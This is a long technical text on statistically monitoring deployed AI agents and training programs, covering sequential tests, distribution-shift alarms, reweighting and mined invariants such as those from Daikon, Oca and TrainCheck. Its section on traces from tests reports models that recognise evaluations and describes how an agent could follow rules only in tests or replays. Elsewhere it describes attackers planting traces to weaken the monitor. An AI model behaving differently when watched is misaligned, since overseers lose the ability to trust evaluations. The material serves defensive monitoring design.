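A gambler who starts with capital of 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. Otherwise the gambler could stop on reaching c and have an expected capital above 1, which fair bets don't allow. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

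An e-process is a more general running measure of evidence. If the assumption under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the operator stops. Ville's rule also applies to it. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) notes that every rule limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm amounts to setting a threshold on some e-process.

A monitor that reports only whether any invariant failed can use a simple e-process. To test whether at most 1% of runs violate a rule, the operator can bet on a rate of 5%. Each violating run then multiplies the capital by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each clean run by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the rate rises to 5%, the capital typically grows from 1 to 100 in about 110 runs. If it rises only to 2%, the capital tends to shrink and the test will probably miss the change. To avoid depending on one guess, the operator can divide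 the initial capital among several bets. Vovk and colleagues divide theirs between small p-values, large p-values and not betting, and keep shifting a little of it among the three.

The score also affects how soon an alarm follows a change. Vovk and colleagues had models predict the quality of a stream of wines that switched from white to red. The median alarm came after 55 red wines when the score was the signed error of a neural network, and after 720 when it was the absolute error of another kind of model.

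### Ever a false alarm, or one in a million runs

A gambler who keeps betting against a true assumption gradually loses almost all their capital. With the bet on a 5% rate, the typical capital after 1,000 normal runs is about 2 × 10^−11. Detecting a change at that point takes about 700 runs, instead of about 110 for a change at the start, because the gambler first has to win back the losses. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million normal observations was 10^−1720.

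Two older methods, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, solve this by tracking gamblers who start at different times. CUSUM uses the capital of the most successful gambler, while Shiryaev–Roberts uses the total capital of all of them. If either method raises an alarm when this value reaches c, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least c runs. *E-detectors* (2022) extends the approach to evidence that doesn't come from a martingale.

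With a threshold of one million, a shop with 1,000 refunds a day can expect a false alarm about every three years. If the shop runs long enough, it may be certain to get one, whereas Ville's rule with a threshold of 100 leaves a 99% chance of never getting any. In exchange for accepting this risk, the shop can detect a change about as quickly in the third year as in the first month.

A detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a rule that raises an alarm on the first run half the time, and otherwise waits until run two million, has an average of about one million runs. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by fixed times. Shiryaev–Roberts-type detectors already have such a limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for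 nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that their chance of a false alarm in the first m runs is at most m/A, where A is the threshold. For A = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, that is 1%.

The actual times of false alarms still vary widely. When Vovk and colleagues simulated Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of one million, a quarter of the false alarms came before observation 320,000 and another quarter came after observation 1,561,000.

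Limiting the probability of any false alarm makes sense for a pilot that lasts a few weeks, but the average run length is usually the better target for a monitor that will run for years.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

A conformal test martingale reacts to any change in the scores, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only if the model's error rate, or another measure of loss, has increased by more than a chosen tolerance:

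1. From labelled runs collected before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound U on the old error rate.
2. As labels for new runs arrive, compute a lower confidence bound L on the new error rate that is valid at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 0.5%, the chance of ever raising an alarm over a tolerable change is at most 1%. The method allows the distribution to keep drifting and doesn't require anyone to identify the kind of shift.

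It does need true labels for a representative sample of runs. The shop could have someone review 50 random refunds a day, including ones that raised no alarm. This would also reveal some of the harm in the right-hand column of the table, but it would miss recall customers whom the agent turned away unless the sample also included conversations without a refund.

A looser bound on the old error rate lets more harm pass unnoticed. If 60 of 3,000 old runs were faulty, the old error rate was about 2%. At 97.5% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how variable the errors are, puts the upper limit at about 4.5%, while a binomial bound puts it at about 2.6%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm threshold for L is 5.5% under Hoeffding's inequality and 3.6% under the binomial bound.

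When the distribution keeps changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a late increase in errors. After 10,000 runs with a 2% error rate, a jump to 6% takes another 3,333 runs to push the average above 3%. To detect such changes faster, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm (the average run length) instead of the probability of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method has a shorter expected detection delay when the increase in loss is larger.

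Human labels are expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model, the judge, to label most runs. Suppose the judge flags 5% of the unlabelled runs as faulty. On a sample that people have also labelled, it flags 4% and people flag 3%. The judge overestimates by 1 percentage point on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled runs is 5% − 1% = 4%. The method needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy, because new human labels keep correcting the estimate.

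They tested this on a language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. They added harder questions from step 200, and the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. This is a modest improvement, and both monitors missed the problem for more than 200 steps. The experiments mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing only 1% would have lengthened the delay. The alarm came earlier, at step 450 on average, with a better judge (GPT-4.1) and an adaptive version of the method.

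Monitoring without human labels takes less work, but it depends on assumptions about the deployed model's confidence that are hard to check. In Zhang and colleagues' test on increasingly noisy images, the label-free monitor never raised an alarm.

### Reweighting old traces

When only the mix of inputs has changed, the old calibration runs may still be usable. Weighted conformal methods give more weight to old runs whose inputs have become more common. A run with input x gets weight g(x)/f(x), where f is the old distribution of inputs and g is the new one.

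Suppose that 100 of 1,000 calibration runs come from customers with a gift card on file, and 20 of these runs violate at least one invariant. Of the other 900 runs, nine do. A new run by a gift card customer violates one invariant, so its ordinary p-value is (1 + 29)/1,001, or 0.03. But gift card customers have since grown from 10% to 40% of the total. Each of their runs now gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each other run gets 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. The weighted p-value is

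(4 + 4 × 20 + 0.67 × 9) / (4 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

At α = 5%, the unweighted monitor raises an alarm and the weighted one does not.

The method needs accurate weights, but nobody will know them exactly for whole conversations. Operators can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Weighting can't correct for a kind of input absent from the old traces, such as the first order in euros. The method also assumes that the right answer to each input hasn't changed. Using it for violation scores requires that the agent still behaves as before on each kind of input.

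*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that can test these assumptions. It runs one conformal test martingale on the inputs alone and a main martingale on the prediction errors. When the first detects a change, the main martingale starts to reweight the old data. If the reweighting works, the main martingale stays low and the system raises no alarm. If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one rises, the relation between inputs and right answers has probably changed. An updated model could produce the same pattern, so an operator would still need the probes.

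In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues made a change that left the model's prediction intervals at least as reliable as before. An ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one didn't. To detect real changes in three datasets, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 observations on average, while a sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same 1% limit on false alarms needed 537 to 803.

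A later correction to the *WATCH* theorem added the condition that a shift may depend on which earlier observations occurred, but not on their order. A fraudster who adjusts each attempt to the agent's last refusal would break this condition, so the guarantee is poorly suited to adversaries.

### When to mine again

If the change is legitimate, the operator can mine new invariants, but how often depends on how quickly new runs accumulate. A false alarm rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 calibration runs, which a shop with 1,000 refunds a day collects in three days and a shop with 50 a day collects in two months.

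Vovk and colleagues propose two schedules for retraining a predictor that also suit mining. The first fixes the retraining date in advance and moves it earlier only if there is strong evidence of a change. The second calls for retraining only after an alarm. When an invariant monitor raises an alarm, the cause should be diagnosed before mining again, because mining after an unwanted model update would turn the new model's faults into rules.

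To choose traces for mining, Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent data until it detects a change, then using only the data after that point. This gives the miner a uniform set of traces, but they may all be bad. In the wine experiment, some martingales stopped growing after enough red wines had arrived, because each p-value compares a new wine with all earlier ones, and red had become normal. Using a fixed set of approved calibration runs avoids this problem.

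Repeated mining can build a slow decline into the specification in the same way. Suppose the agent may offer goodwill credits, and the miner sets the limit at the largest recent credit, currently $20. If the largest credit grows by 5% a month, the limit reaches about $64 after two years, although no single month looked unusual. Rules that must hold in every trace disappear more abruptly, because one violation is enough to remove them. Once the agent skips the customer's confirmation in 0.1% of runs, the rule requiring confirmation has only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 new traces. After the rule is gone, the skip rate can climb to 10% without triggering an alarm.

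The operator should compare each new set of rules with the first approved set, not just last month's. A person should review every rule that the miner dropped or loosened. Rules that someone has verified as policy, such as the confirmation rule, should stay in the monitor until the policy changes, whatever the new traces contain.

Operators may also be tempted to restart the sequential test with each new set of rules. If every monthly restart has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the total over five years can reach 45%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) keeps a single false alarm budget across refreshes, whether the operator recalibrates on fresh data or replaces the model. Over 100 refreshes with a budget of 10%, its false alarm rate was 4.9%. In replays of a language model's answers with a 5% budget, the method raised an alarm on all 210 sequences with a harmful shift and on none of the 192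 with a harmless one.

Attackers can exploit repeated mining by planting traces. Suppose the monitor enforces the mined rule "the gift card has been on file for at least 30 days", which catches thieves who add their own card to a stolen account. An attacker buys a $5 item honestly, adds a new gift card, returns the item and asks for the refund on that card. The refund is legitimate, so even a careful reviewer will accept it. A strict miner will then drop the rule from next month's monitor because of that one violation.

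Tolerating a few violations makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If the miner keeps rules that fail in up to ten of 10,000 runs, the attacker needs 11 small purchases. Counting customers instead of runs makes the attack harder, as does holding traces back for some weeks, until complaints and disputed payments have revealed the fraudulent ones. But neither stops a patient attacker who makes genuine purchases. Narrowing the rule, for example by exempting refunds of up to $5, is safer than dropping it, because the planted run then changes only how the monitor treats similar cases.

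### Traces from tests

Before launch, the only available traces come from tests, usually with simulated customers. Those customers may be more polite or predictable than real ones, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

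A model can consider that it might be being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a more direct measure from Anthropic's audits of the same model. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge that reviewed the model's internal activity linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

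If a refund agent is more careful in tests than with real customers, the miner may find strict rules such as "the eligibility check comes before every refund". Live runs that skip the check will then raise alarms, which is useful. But a false alarm rate measured on test runs won't apply to live runs, and reweighting the inputs can't correct it, because the agent acts differently in the two settings even on the same input.

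The probes have the same weakness. If the agent detects replayed conversations and follows the rules only in them, violations will rise among live runs alone, and the operator will wrongly attribute the rise to the customers. To check for this, the operator can replay 1,000 randomly chosen recent live runs, each from the point just before the refund call. If 30 of the live runs broke a rule but only 10 of the replays do, the agent or its serving stack probably treats replays differently. The selection has to be random. If the operator replays only the runs that raised alarms, many of the replays will break no rule because the model samples its replies.

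## Experiments on ordinary programs

Several research groups have checked mined rules, mostly from Daikon, against a program's source code or a repaired version of it, and counted the spurious invariants and missed faults.

### How many rules are spurious

Arvan and colleagues ran a blinded review of 100 rules that Daikon and Oca produced for 19 procedures in six large open-source Java projects. One author rewrote Daikon's rules as Java expressions so that the notation wouldn't reveal their origin. Two other authors then decided whether each rule followed from the program's logic and its programmers' evident intent. They judged 76% of the rules sampled from Daikon and 18% of those from Oca to be spurious.

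The two reviewers agreed on 89 of the 100 rules, and a third author decided the rest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. The difference between the tools is too large to be sampling error, but the percentages are imprecise. With 50 rules per tool, the 95% confidence interval is 62% to 87% for Daikon and 9% to 31% for Oca. The real uncertainty is greater, because rules from the same procedure tend to be right or wrong together. The blinding was also imperfect, because a reviewer who knows Daikon could often recognise its typical rules, such as "this field did not change", in any notation.

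Earlier studies found lower rates. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (*Are My Invariants Valid?*, 2019) had experienced programmers judge about 500 Daikon rules from seven C# projects. Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (*A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, 2009) examined more than 19,500 rule clauses that Daikon inferred for 25 classes (units of code that combine data with procedures). Staats, Hong and colleagues (*Understanding User Understanding*, 2012) tried to refute Daikon's rules for three small Java classes, both with long random tests and by hand.

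| Study | Programs | Share of Daikon's rules that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arvan and colleagues | six large Java projects | 76% |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | seven C# projects | 43%, and another 26% were irrelevant |
| Polikarpova and colleagues | 25 classes from libraries and students | about a third, including irrelevant rules |
| Staats and colleagues | three small Java classes | 17% to 35%, not counting rules about inputs |

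The studies define "wrong" differently, but program size probably affects their results too. Hellendoorn and colleagues attribute the 2009 study's better results to its use of isolated library classes of at most 1,500 lines. Tests can cover most of what such a class does. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) likewise found that small test suites captured nearly all the behaviour that one kind of automatic program checker needed.

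The miner can go wrong in more ways on larger programs. One of the C# projects has a procedure that adds a number to a counter. The tests ran it many times, but only once per counter, so Daikon inferred that the counter is always 0 when the procedure starts. A refund agent is probably more like these larger programs, because no set of traces covers much of what customers might ask for.

### Fewer and better-aimed candidates

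For the entry and exit of each procedure, Oca gives a language model the source code and a description of the surrounding class, and asks for up to five rules. It drops any that are malformed or trivially true, inserts the others into the program as checks, and runs the project's tests. It then reports every rule that the tests reached at least once and never broke.

One procedure in Spring, a widely used Java framework, converts a value to a requested type. Oca found that if the value already fits the requested type, the procedure returns it unchanged. For the same procedure, Daikon reported only that a certain field keeps its value.

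Daikon reported about 498,000 rules for the six projects, and Oca reported about 20,500. At a minute per rule, a person would need about 8,300 hours to read Daikon's list and 340 hours to read Oca's.

Fewer candidates mean fewer chances for a meaningless one to survive. Oca's candidates are also more likely to be meaningful, because a language model that has read the code mostly proposes rules that a programmer might have intended. If four of its five proposals at a program point are correct, at most one spurious rule can survive there, even if the tests hardly exercise that point. Oca can therefore do without a coincidence test, but it depends on the model's judgement, since a plausible but wrong proposal needs to pass only one check.

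Oca also used less time and disk space overall. For 11 projects, it took 566 minutes and 27 GB, while Daikon took 2,817 minutes and 827 GB, though Oca's language model cost about $55. However, a single project accounted for more than half of Daikon's time, and Daikon was faster on four of the 11, including Spring, where it took 2 minutes and Oca took 91. Daikon's main overhead was recording huge traces, which a shop with a small table of refunds wouldn't have.

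The approach relies on the names, comments and explicit conditions in source code. A neural network has none of these, and recorded inputs and outputs are a poor substitute. Arvan and colleagues tried a variant that added values from test runs to the code in the prompt. They inspected ten procedures and found that the language model sometimes made the same mistake as Daikon, generalising from the sample by proposing rules about the particular values it had been shown, such as their numeric range.

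Other documents can supply the intent. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a program's tests but deliberately withholds the code of the tested procedures. Programmers state in each test what the result should be, and the model generalises this into a checker that can run while the program is in use. From 400 tests of four large systems, FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers, and 300 of them also passed the systems' full test suites. A shop could try the same with its refund policy and a set of example conversations with approved outcomes.

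FlyCatcher also provides some evidence on false alarms outside the test suites. Souza and colleagues ran each checker for five minutes on a five-server installation with simulated network faults. On Zookeeper, a system that coordinates servers, 169 of 5.5 million checks failed, or 0.003%. They call this very few, but if all 80 Zookeeper checkers ran at once, the same failures would produce more than 30 alarms a minute. A few bad checkers may have caused most of the failures, and deleting those checkers would then help. On Cassandra, a database, none of 37,600 checks failed, but by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.008%, which is above the rate on Zookeeper.

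### Ranking rules by learned validity

Hellendoorn and colleagues tried to keep Daikon's kind of candidates and train a neural network to recognise the valid ones. They needed many labelled examples, so they generated the labels automatically:

1. Run a random 10% of a project's tests, and repeat this 100 times with different selections.
2. Mine rules from each of the 100 traces, using a simpler and faster miner than Daikon.
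3. Label a rule "valid" if it held in every trace that included the procedure, and "invalid" otherwise.

This gave about 95,000 labelled rules from eight projects. The invalid ones made good training examples because they were plausible enough for a miner to report. The network received a procedure's code with the rule inserted and estimated the probability that the rule was valid. For each project, Hellendoorn and colleagues trained it on the other seven.

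On the rules that people had labelled, the network scored a valid rule above an invalid one 83.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A version that saw only the rule, not the code, reached 60.9%. In one example, a procedure begins by checking whether a variable is null. Daikon inferred that the variable is never null, but the check would be pointless if that were true. The full network ranked this rule in the bottom half, while the version without the code put it in the top 20%.

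The two versions differed by only one to three percentage points on the automatic labels, so an evaluation based on held-out tests alone would have made reading the code seem barely helpful. Nearly 30% of the rules that people had judged invalid were labeled valid because they held in every trace. Held-out traces have the same weakness when an operator uses them to filter rules. If the whole collection lacks a kind of run, splitting it differently won't reveal the rules that such a run would break.

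New kinds of runs can reveal some invalid rules. In *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples*, Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues have a language model write additional tests to break inferred rules. According to Arvan and colleagues, this removed up to 12% of the invalid rules without losing valid ones. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be to simulate customers who make unusual but legitimate requests.

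### Faults that break no rule

A low share of spurious rules is of little use if the remaining rules don't catch faults. Arvan and colleagues tested whether mined rules catch faults, using 25 real bugs from five Java projects. They mined rules from each faulty program using only the tests that didn't reveal the bug, and then ran the tests that did. A tool counted as exposing the bug if these tests broke at least one of its rules that the repaired program never broke. Oca exposed nine bugs and Daikon exposed four.

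Five of the nine bugs that Oca exposed came from a single project, where Daikon exposed one. Of the other 20 bugs, Oca exposed four and Daikon three. Daikon also exposed at least one bug that Oca missed, so even with the overlap between their results most favourable to Oca, two equally good tools would differ this much by chance about one time in eight. The experiment also excludes false alarms by design, because it requires that the repaired program never break the rule. It therefore shows that the output contained a useful rule, but not how many false alarms would have come with it.

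*SEMLOC* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger sample of missed faults. It covers 809 faulty Python procedures from 750 projects. In each, a mistake in one expression produces a wrong value. The sample excludes procedures that crash on the faulty line. Wrong values resemble a model's wrong answers more than crashes do. Daikon inferred an average of 78 rules per procedure from the passing tests, but in 451 procedures (56%), no failing test violated any of them.

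One of their examples shows how a miner can miss such a fault. A softmax procedure should subtract the largest score from every score, but it adds it instead. For small inputs the output is still correct, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For large inputs the numbers overflow and the result is meaningless. The rule "no shifted score is positive" describes the mistake exactly, but the runs with small inputs violate it too, so a miner that learns from successful runs would discard it at once. Filtering traces by outcome therefore doesn't guarantee that the steps that led to it were correct.

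Yang and colleagues also asked four language models for rules, and compared how well the violations identified the faulty line:

| | Daikon | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rules per program | 78.0 | 3.4 |
| Faulty line ranked first | 3.8% | 32.2% |
| Faulty line in the top five | 10.0% | 65.0% |

This comparison strongly favours the language models, because their prompt included the failing tests and error messages. A monitor would not have these, since its rules have to exist before the fault appears. Daikon also had little data, about 14 passing tests per program on average. Yang and colleagues also dropped its rules that compare a value with an earlier state, such as the rule that `inc` increases the stored number by `y`. With more runs and all its rules, Daikon would probably miss fewer faults.

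The language models' rules were often wrong too, and only 59% held on the repaired program. About half of the rules that failing tests violated did not describe the intended behaviour. These errors did less harm in debugging, where the tool SemLoc uses a violation as a hint and then tests a repair. A monitor that enforced the same rules would raise false alarms.

Some faults go unnoticed because the miner never finds the rule that would catch them. Polikarpova and colleagues compared Daikon's rules with contracts, the rules that programmers write into their code. Daikon produced about five times as many relevant rules as the programmers had written, but it found only about 60% of theirs. Meyer concludes in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines* that people and machines are good at different things.

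Programmers' contracts are a modest standard, however. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* found that about three quarters of the contracts in a group of open-source projects only check that data is present. The obvious course for a shop is to write down the rules it already knows and use mining to look for others.

### Can people pick out the wrong rules?

The procedure for building a monitor relies on a person to delete spurious rules. Staats and colleagues tested how well people do this. They had each of 30 students study one of the three Java classes and mark a list of 84 to 127 Daikon rules as correct or incorrect. The students misjudged an average of 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct rules and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university.

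Suppose a reviewer with these error rates goes through 100 rules from each tool, with the shares of spurious rules that Arvan and colleagues found:

| | Daikon | Oca |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious before review | 76% | 18% |
| Spurious after review, lowest error rates | 48% | 6% |
| Spurious after review, highest error rates | 73% | 16% |

At the highest error rates, review barely changes the share of spurious rules and discards nearly a third of the correct ones. These figures are rough because the students judged different rules from different programs, but they suggest that reducing the number of bad candidates beforehand helps more than asking a person to find them afterwards.

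Staats and colleagues found no simple explanation for the errors. The students' grades, their experience and the length of a rule made little difference. The error rate for incorrect rules was highest for the smallest class, a stack. Most students wrongly accepted a rule that reading the top of the stack returns null exactly when the stack is empty. The code seems to confirm this, but a user can also put a null on the stack. A shop's reviewer could make the same kind of mistake by accepting "the refund goes to the original payment method" without considering gift cards.

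An earlier user study by Nimmer and Ernst concluded that removing incorrect rules was fairly easy. Its participants had an automatic checker that could flag rules it couldn't prove, whereas the students worked from printouts. An operator can't give reviewers such a checker for a language model, but can show them runs that nearly broke the rule, or simulate a few that break it.

The students' task was easier in one respect than the shop reviewer's would be, because they were told to assume that the program was correct and only had to decide whether each rule matched its current behaviour. Staats and colleagues also removed the rules about a procedure's inputs, because a tester can't know which inputs the programmer meant to allow. The study therefore didn't test whether people can recognise *intended* behaviour, which someone reviewing an agent's rules must do.

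### From programs to learned models

Rules mined from a learned model can't be checked against readable code, because the model has none. The model also can't be repaired cleanly, because retraining it to remove one fault usually changes other behaviour. Comparing the mined rules with a written policy would reveal rules that the policy doesn't require, but not whether the model will keep following the required ones.

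The experiments also avoid randomness. Arvan and colleagues removed tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, and Yang and colleagues kept a program only if its tests gave identical results three times. These criteria would exclude a language model that samples its replies, so the experiments don't show what happens to a rule that the system follows 98% of the time.

The percentages are unlikely to hold for AI models, since even among ordinary programs the share of Daikon's rules that were wrong ranged from under a fifth to three quarters.

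The results apply most directly to the software around a model, such as the refund agent's tools, which are ordinary programs with source code and repeatable tests. For example, a shop could use Oca on the Java code that calculates the authorised amount and have programmers check the rules against that code. This would help make the amount correct, but the model would still decide when to issue a refund and what to tell the customer.

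## Experiments on model training runs

The program that trains a neural network is ordinary software, and a bug in it can damage the model without causing a crash. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 of these silent errors. User code and the training framework each caused 32%, and the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other sources. Their tool, TrainCheck, mines invariants from working training programs and checks whether other training programs satisfy them as they run. It does not check the trained model's answers.

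Developers usually watch the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall during training. But the loss is noisy and often keeps falling when something is broken. TrainCheck instead checks what happens within each iteration, in which the program processes one batch of examples and updates the model's weights.

### Five relations

TrainCheck records calls to library functions, and changes to the model and to the optimizer, the component that updates the weights. It doesn't store whole tensors (arrays of numbers), only a hash of each one, a short code that changes if any number in the tensor changes. It also records context, such as the iteration number and the GPU. Its templates, called relations, describe events in a training program rather than simple comparisons of numbers:

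| Relation | Requirement | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | two variables stay equal as their values change | two copies of the same weights are equal |
| EventContain | one event happens during another | the optimizer's `step` function changes the weights |
| APISequence | certain functions all run, in a fixed order | `zero_grad` clears the old gradients before `backward` computes new ones |
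| APIArg | an argument is the same, or different, in all calls | every data-loading process gets a different random seed |
| APIOutput | a function's result meets a constraint | the input processor returns as many items as it received |

(Gradients are the numbers that tell the optimizer how to change each weight.)

Mining then takes three steps:

1. **Generate hypotheses.** If two recorded values ever match, TrainCheck proposes that they always do. It states the hypothesis for types of variable. In one small run, 104 individual weight variables would have formed 5,356 pairs, but a single hypothesis about the type "weights" covers them all.
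2. **Validate.** TrainCheck goes through the traces and sorts every case into passing and failing examples. Daikon would drop the candidate at the first failure, but TrainCheck keeps it.
3. **Deduce a precondition.** TrainCheck looks for a set of conditions that all hold in every passing example but never all hold in a failing one. If it finds none, it drops the hypothesis.

A condition can require that a field has a particular value, has the same value in all records of an example, has different values, or is present. If no single set of conditions works, TrainCheck splits the passing examples into groups, looks for a precondition for each, and joins the results with "or".

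### The weights of BLOOM-176B

Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM-176B in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. Because the model was too big for one GPU, the engineers split most layers across several, a method called tensor parallelism. They copied the small LayerNorm layers whole to each GPU, and those copies have to stay identical.

A bug in the optimizer applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, to only the first copy of each LayerNorm layer, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days.

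The rule "weights on different GPUs are equal" would have caught the bug, but it is false for the split layers. The conference slides by Jiang and colleagues show how TrainCheck finds where it applies, using three simplified records:

| Record | Weights | GPU number | Split across GPUs | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `layernorm.weight` | 0 | no | 411977 |
| 2 | `layernorm.weight` | 1 | no | 411977 |
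| 3 | `dense_h_to_4h.bias` | 1 | yes | 650462 |

Records 1 and 2 form a passing example because their hashes match. Record 3's hash matches neither, so pairing it with each of them gives two failing examples. In the passing pair, the weights have the same name, neither is split, the GPU numbers differ, and both tensors are in GPU memory. The tensors in both failing pairs are also in GPU memory, so TrainCheck removes that condition as irrelevant. The full rule is that copies of the same unsplit weights on different GPUs are equal in the same iteration.

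TrainCheck mined this rule from an example program that ran on two GPUs with a different optimizer. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, clipping started in the second iteration and the monitor raised an alarm in the third. A difference of 10^−8 in a single weight is enough to break the rule. Only unsplit weights violated it, which drew attention to how the optimizer handled LayerNorm.

### Rare rules and their preconditions

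Without its precondition, the equality rule had one passing example for every 38 failing ones, so a miner that filters rules by how often they hold would have discarded it. Another candidate rule, that a tensor is in GPU memory exactly when it needs gradients, held 99% of the time. TrainCheck rejected it because no precondition separated the exceptions from the cases where it held. Jiang and colleagues conclude that how often a training rule holds is a poor guide to whether it is valid.

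This is a good argument against filtering a rule before looking for its precondition. With its precondition added, the BLOOM rule held in every case it covered, so a statistical filter would not reject it. Daikon could also handle such a rule if a person configured it to treat split and unsplit layers separately. TrainCheck's advance is to find this distinction automatically in the recorded fields.

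But a search through many fields can succeed by chance. Suppose every example has 40 irrelevant yes-or-no fields with random values. With three passing and three failing examples, about ten fields will agree across the passing ones. The chance that all three failing examples differ from the passing ones in at least one of those fields is about 99%, and in that case TrainCheck would accept a meaningless precondition. With 20 independent passing examples, the chance is below one in 10,000. Splitting the passing examples into groups raises the chance again, because each group is smaller.

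Examples from the same program are not independent, however. TrainCheck's *Quick Start* tutorial shows a rule with 20 passing examples and one failing example. The rule requires `zero_grad` to clear the gradients, except in the first iteration, when there are none to clear. This precondition is correct, but any other field that changed once, after the first iteration, would have separated the examples just as well. Similarly, if a rule always holds in one program and always fails in another, hundreds of examples amount to only two observations, and any setting that differs between the programs can become the precondition.

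A bad precondition can also hide a fault. Copies with equal weights normally have equal gradients, so "the gradients are equal" could serve as the precondition of the BLOOM rule. The bug made the gradients differ, so this precondition would have turned the rule off when the bug occurred. Jiang and colleagues prevent this with a handwritten restriction that a rule comparing tensors can't use other tensors in its precondition.

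This filter does not remove rules that never failed in the traces. TrainCheck has no failing examples to separate from passing ones, so it keeps these rules without a precondition. Daikon's coincidence test is meant for such rules. In the experiments, these unconditional rules generally applied to fewer other programs than conditional rules did.

### Errors caught and missed

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one iteration. In ten of those cases the violated rules identified the exact cause, and in the other eight they pointed close to it. Three kinds of detector that watched signals such as loss and accuracy together found only two of the errors, and a tool that checks tensor shapes found one.

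An error counted as caught if TrainCheck raised an alarm on the faulty program that it didn't raise on the repaired one. The count of 18 caught errors therefore doesn't measure how many irrelevant alarms TrainCheck also raised.

The two misses involved values that TrainCheck doesn't record. In one, the program calculated the wrong number of training steps and stopped early. In the other, a function saved a damaged copy of the model while training ran correctly.

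The result also depends on the example programs. For the 18 detectable errors, Jiang and colleagues repeatedly drew random examples and measured how often the mined rules still caught the error:

| Source of the rules | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the same program with other settings | 91% |
| Two similar programs | 82% |
| Five random tutorials for the framework | 76% |

Rules about rarely used features were the hardest to obtain. One error involved mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to only a few parts of the network. Only one of the 15 available tutorials for that framework used these layers.

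TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs in widely used training libraries. Users had already reported the symptoms, but nobody knew the causes. This is good evidence that the rules help with diagnosis, but weaker evidence that a monitor would have detected the problems before users did.

### Two per cent of the rules

The false positive rate mentioned earlier, below 2%, was for rules that TrainCheck mined from five or six example programs. With only two or three, the rate was below 5%. The experiment used 63 programs in four groups, including image classification and language modelling, and TrainCheck mined the rules for each group from programs in that group.

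Jiang and colleagues don't define the rate's denominator, but it appears to be the number of deployed rules rather than the number of programs. When they applied rules from one group to the others, the rate often fell, for example from 1.54% to 0.93% for language modelling. They attribute this to many rules no longer applying to the new programs, which would lower the rate only if inapplicable rules still counted in the denominator. TrainCheck's output uses the same kind of count.

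The tutorial shows how much this matters. It mines 913 rules from a program that learns to recognise handwritten digits, then checks them on a faulty program that hardly learns anything. The result is "25/913" failed rules. Only 361 rules applied at all, and 20 of the 25 violations were noise, mostly about the order of irrelevant function calls. The same 20 false alarms can therefore give three very different rates:

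| Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| All deployed rules (913) | 2.2% |
| Rules that applied (361) | 5.5% |
| Rules that raised an alarm (25) | 80% |

The other five violations were useful. They showed that `zero_grad` cleared nothing and that the optimizer changed no weights, because the user had frozen the weights that the optimizer was supposed to train.

The faulty job mentioned earlier, with 48 irrelevant violations out of 100, is thus compatible with a rate below 2%. Those 100 violations were also easier to read than 100 unrelated ones would be, because most fell into three groups. Of the 52 relevant violations, 33 reported that the program never called the optimizer's main function, and 18 that the optimizer did no arithmetic. Of the irrelevant ones, 26 reported the same missing mathematical function. An engineer can dismiss that last group at once, but a monitor that stops a job at the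 first alarm could stop it because of a single violation in the group.

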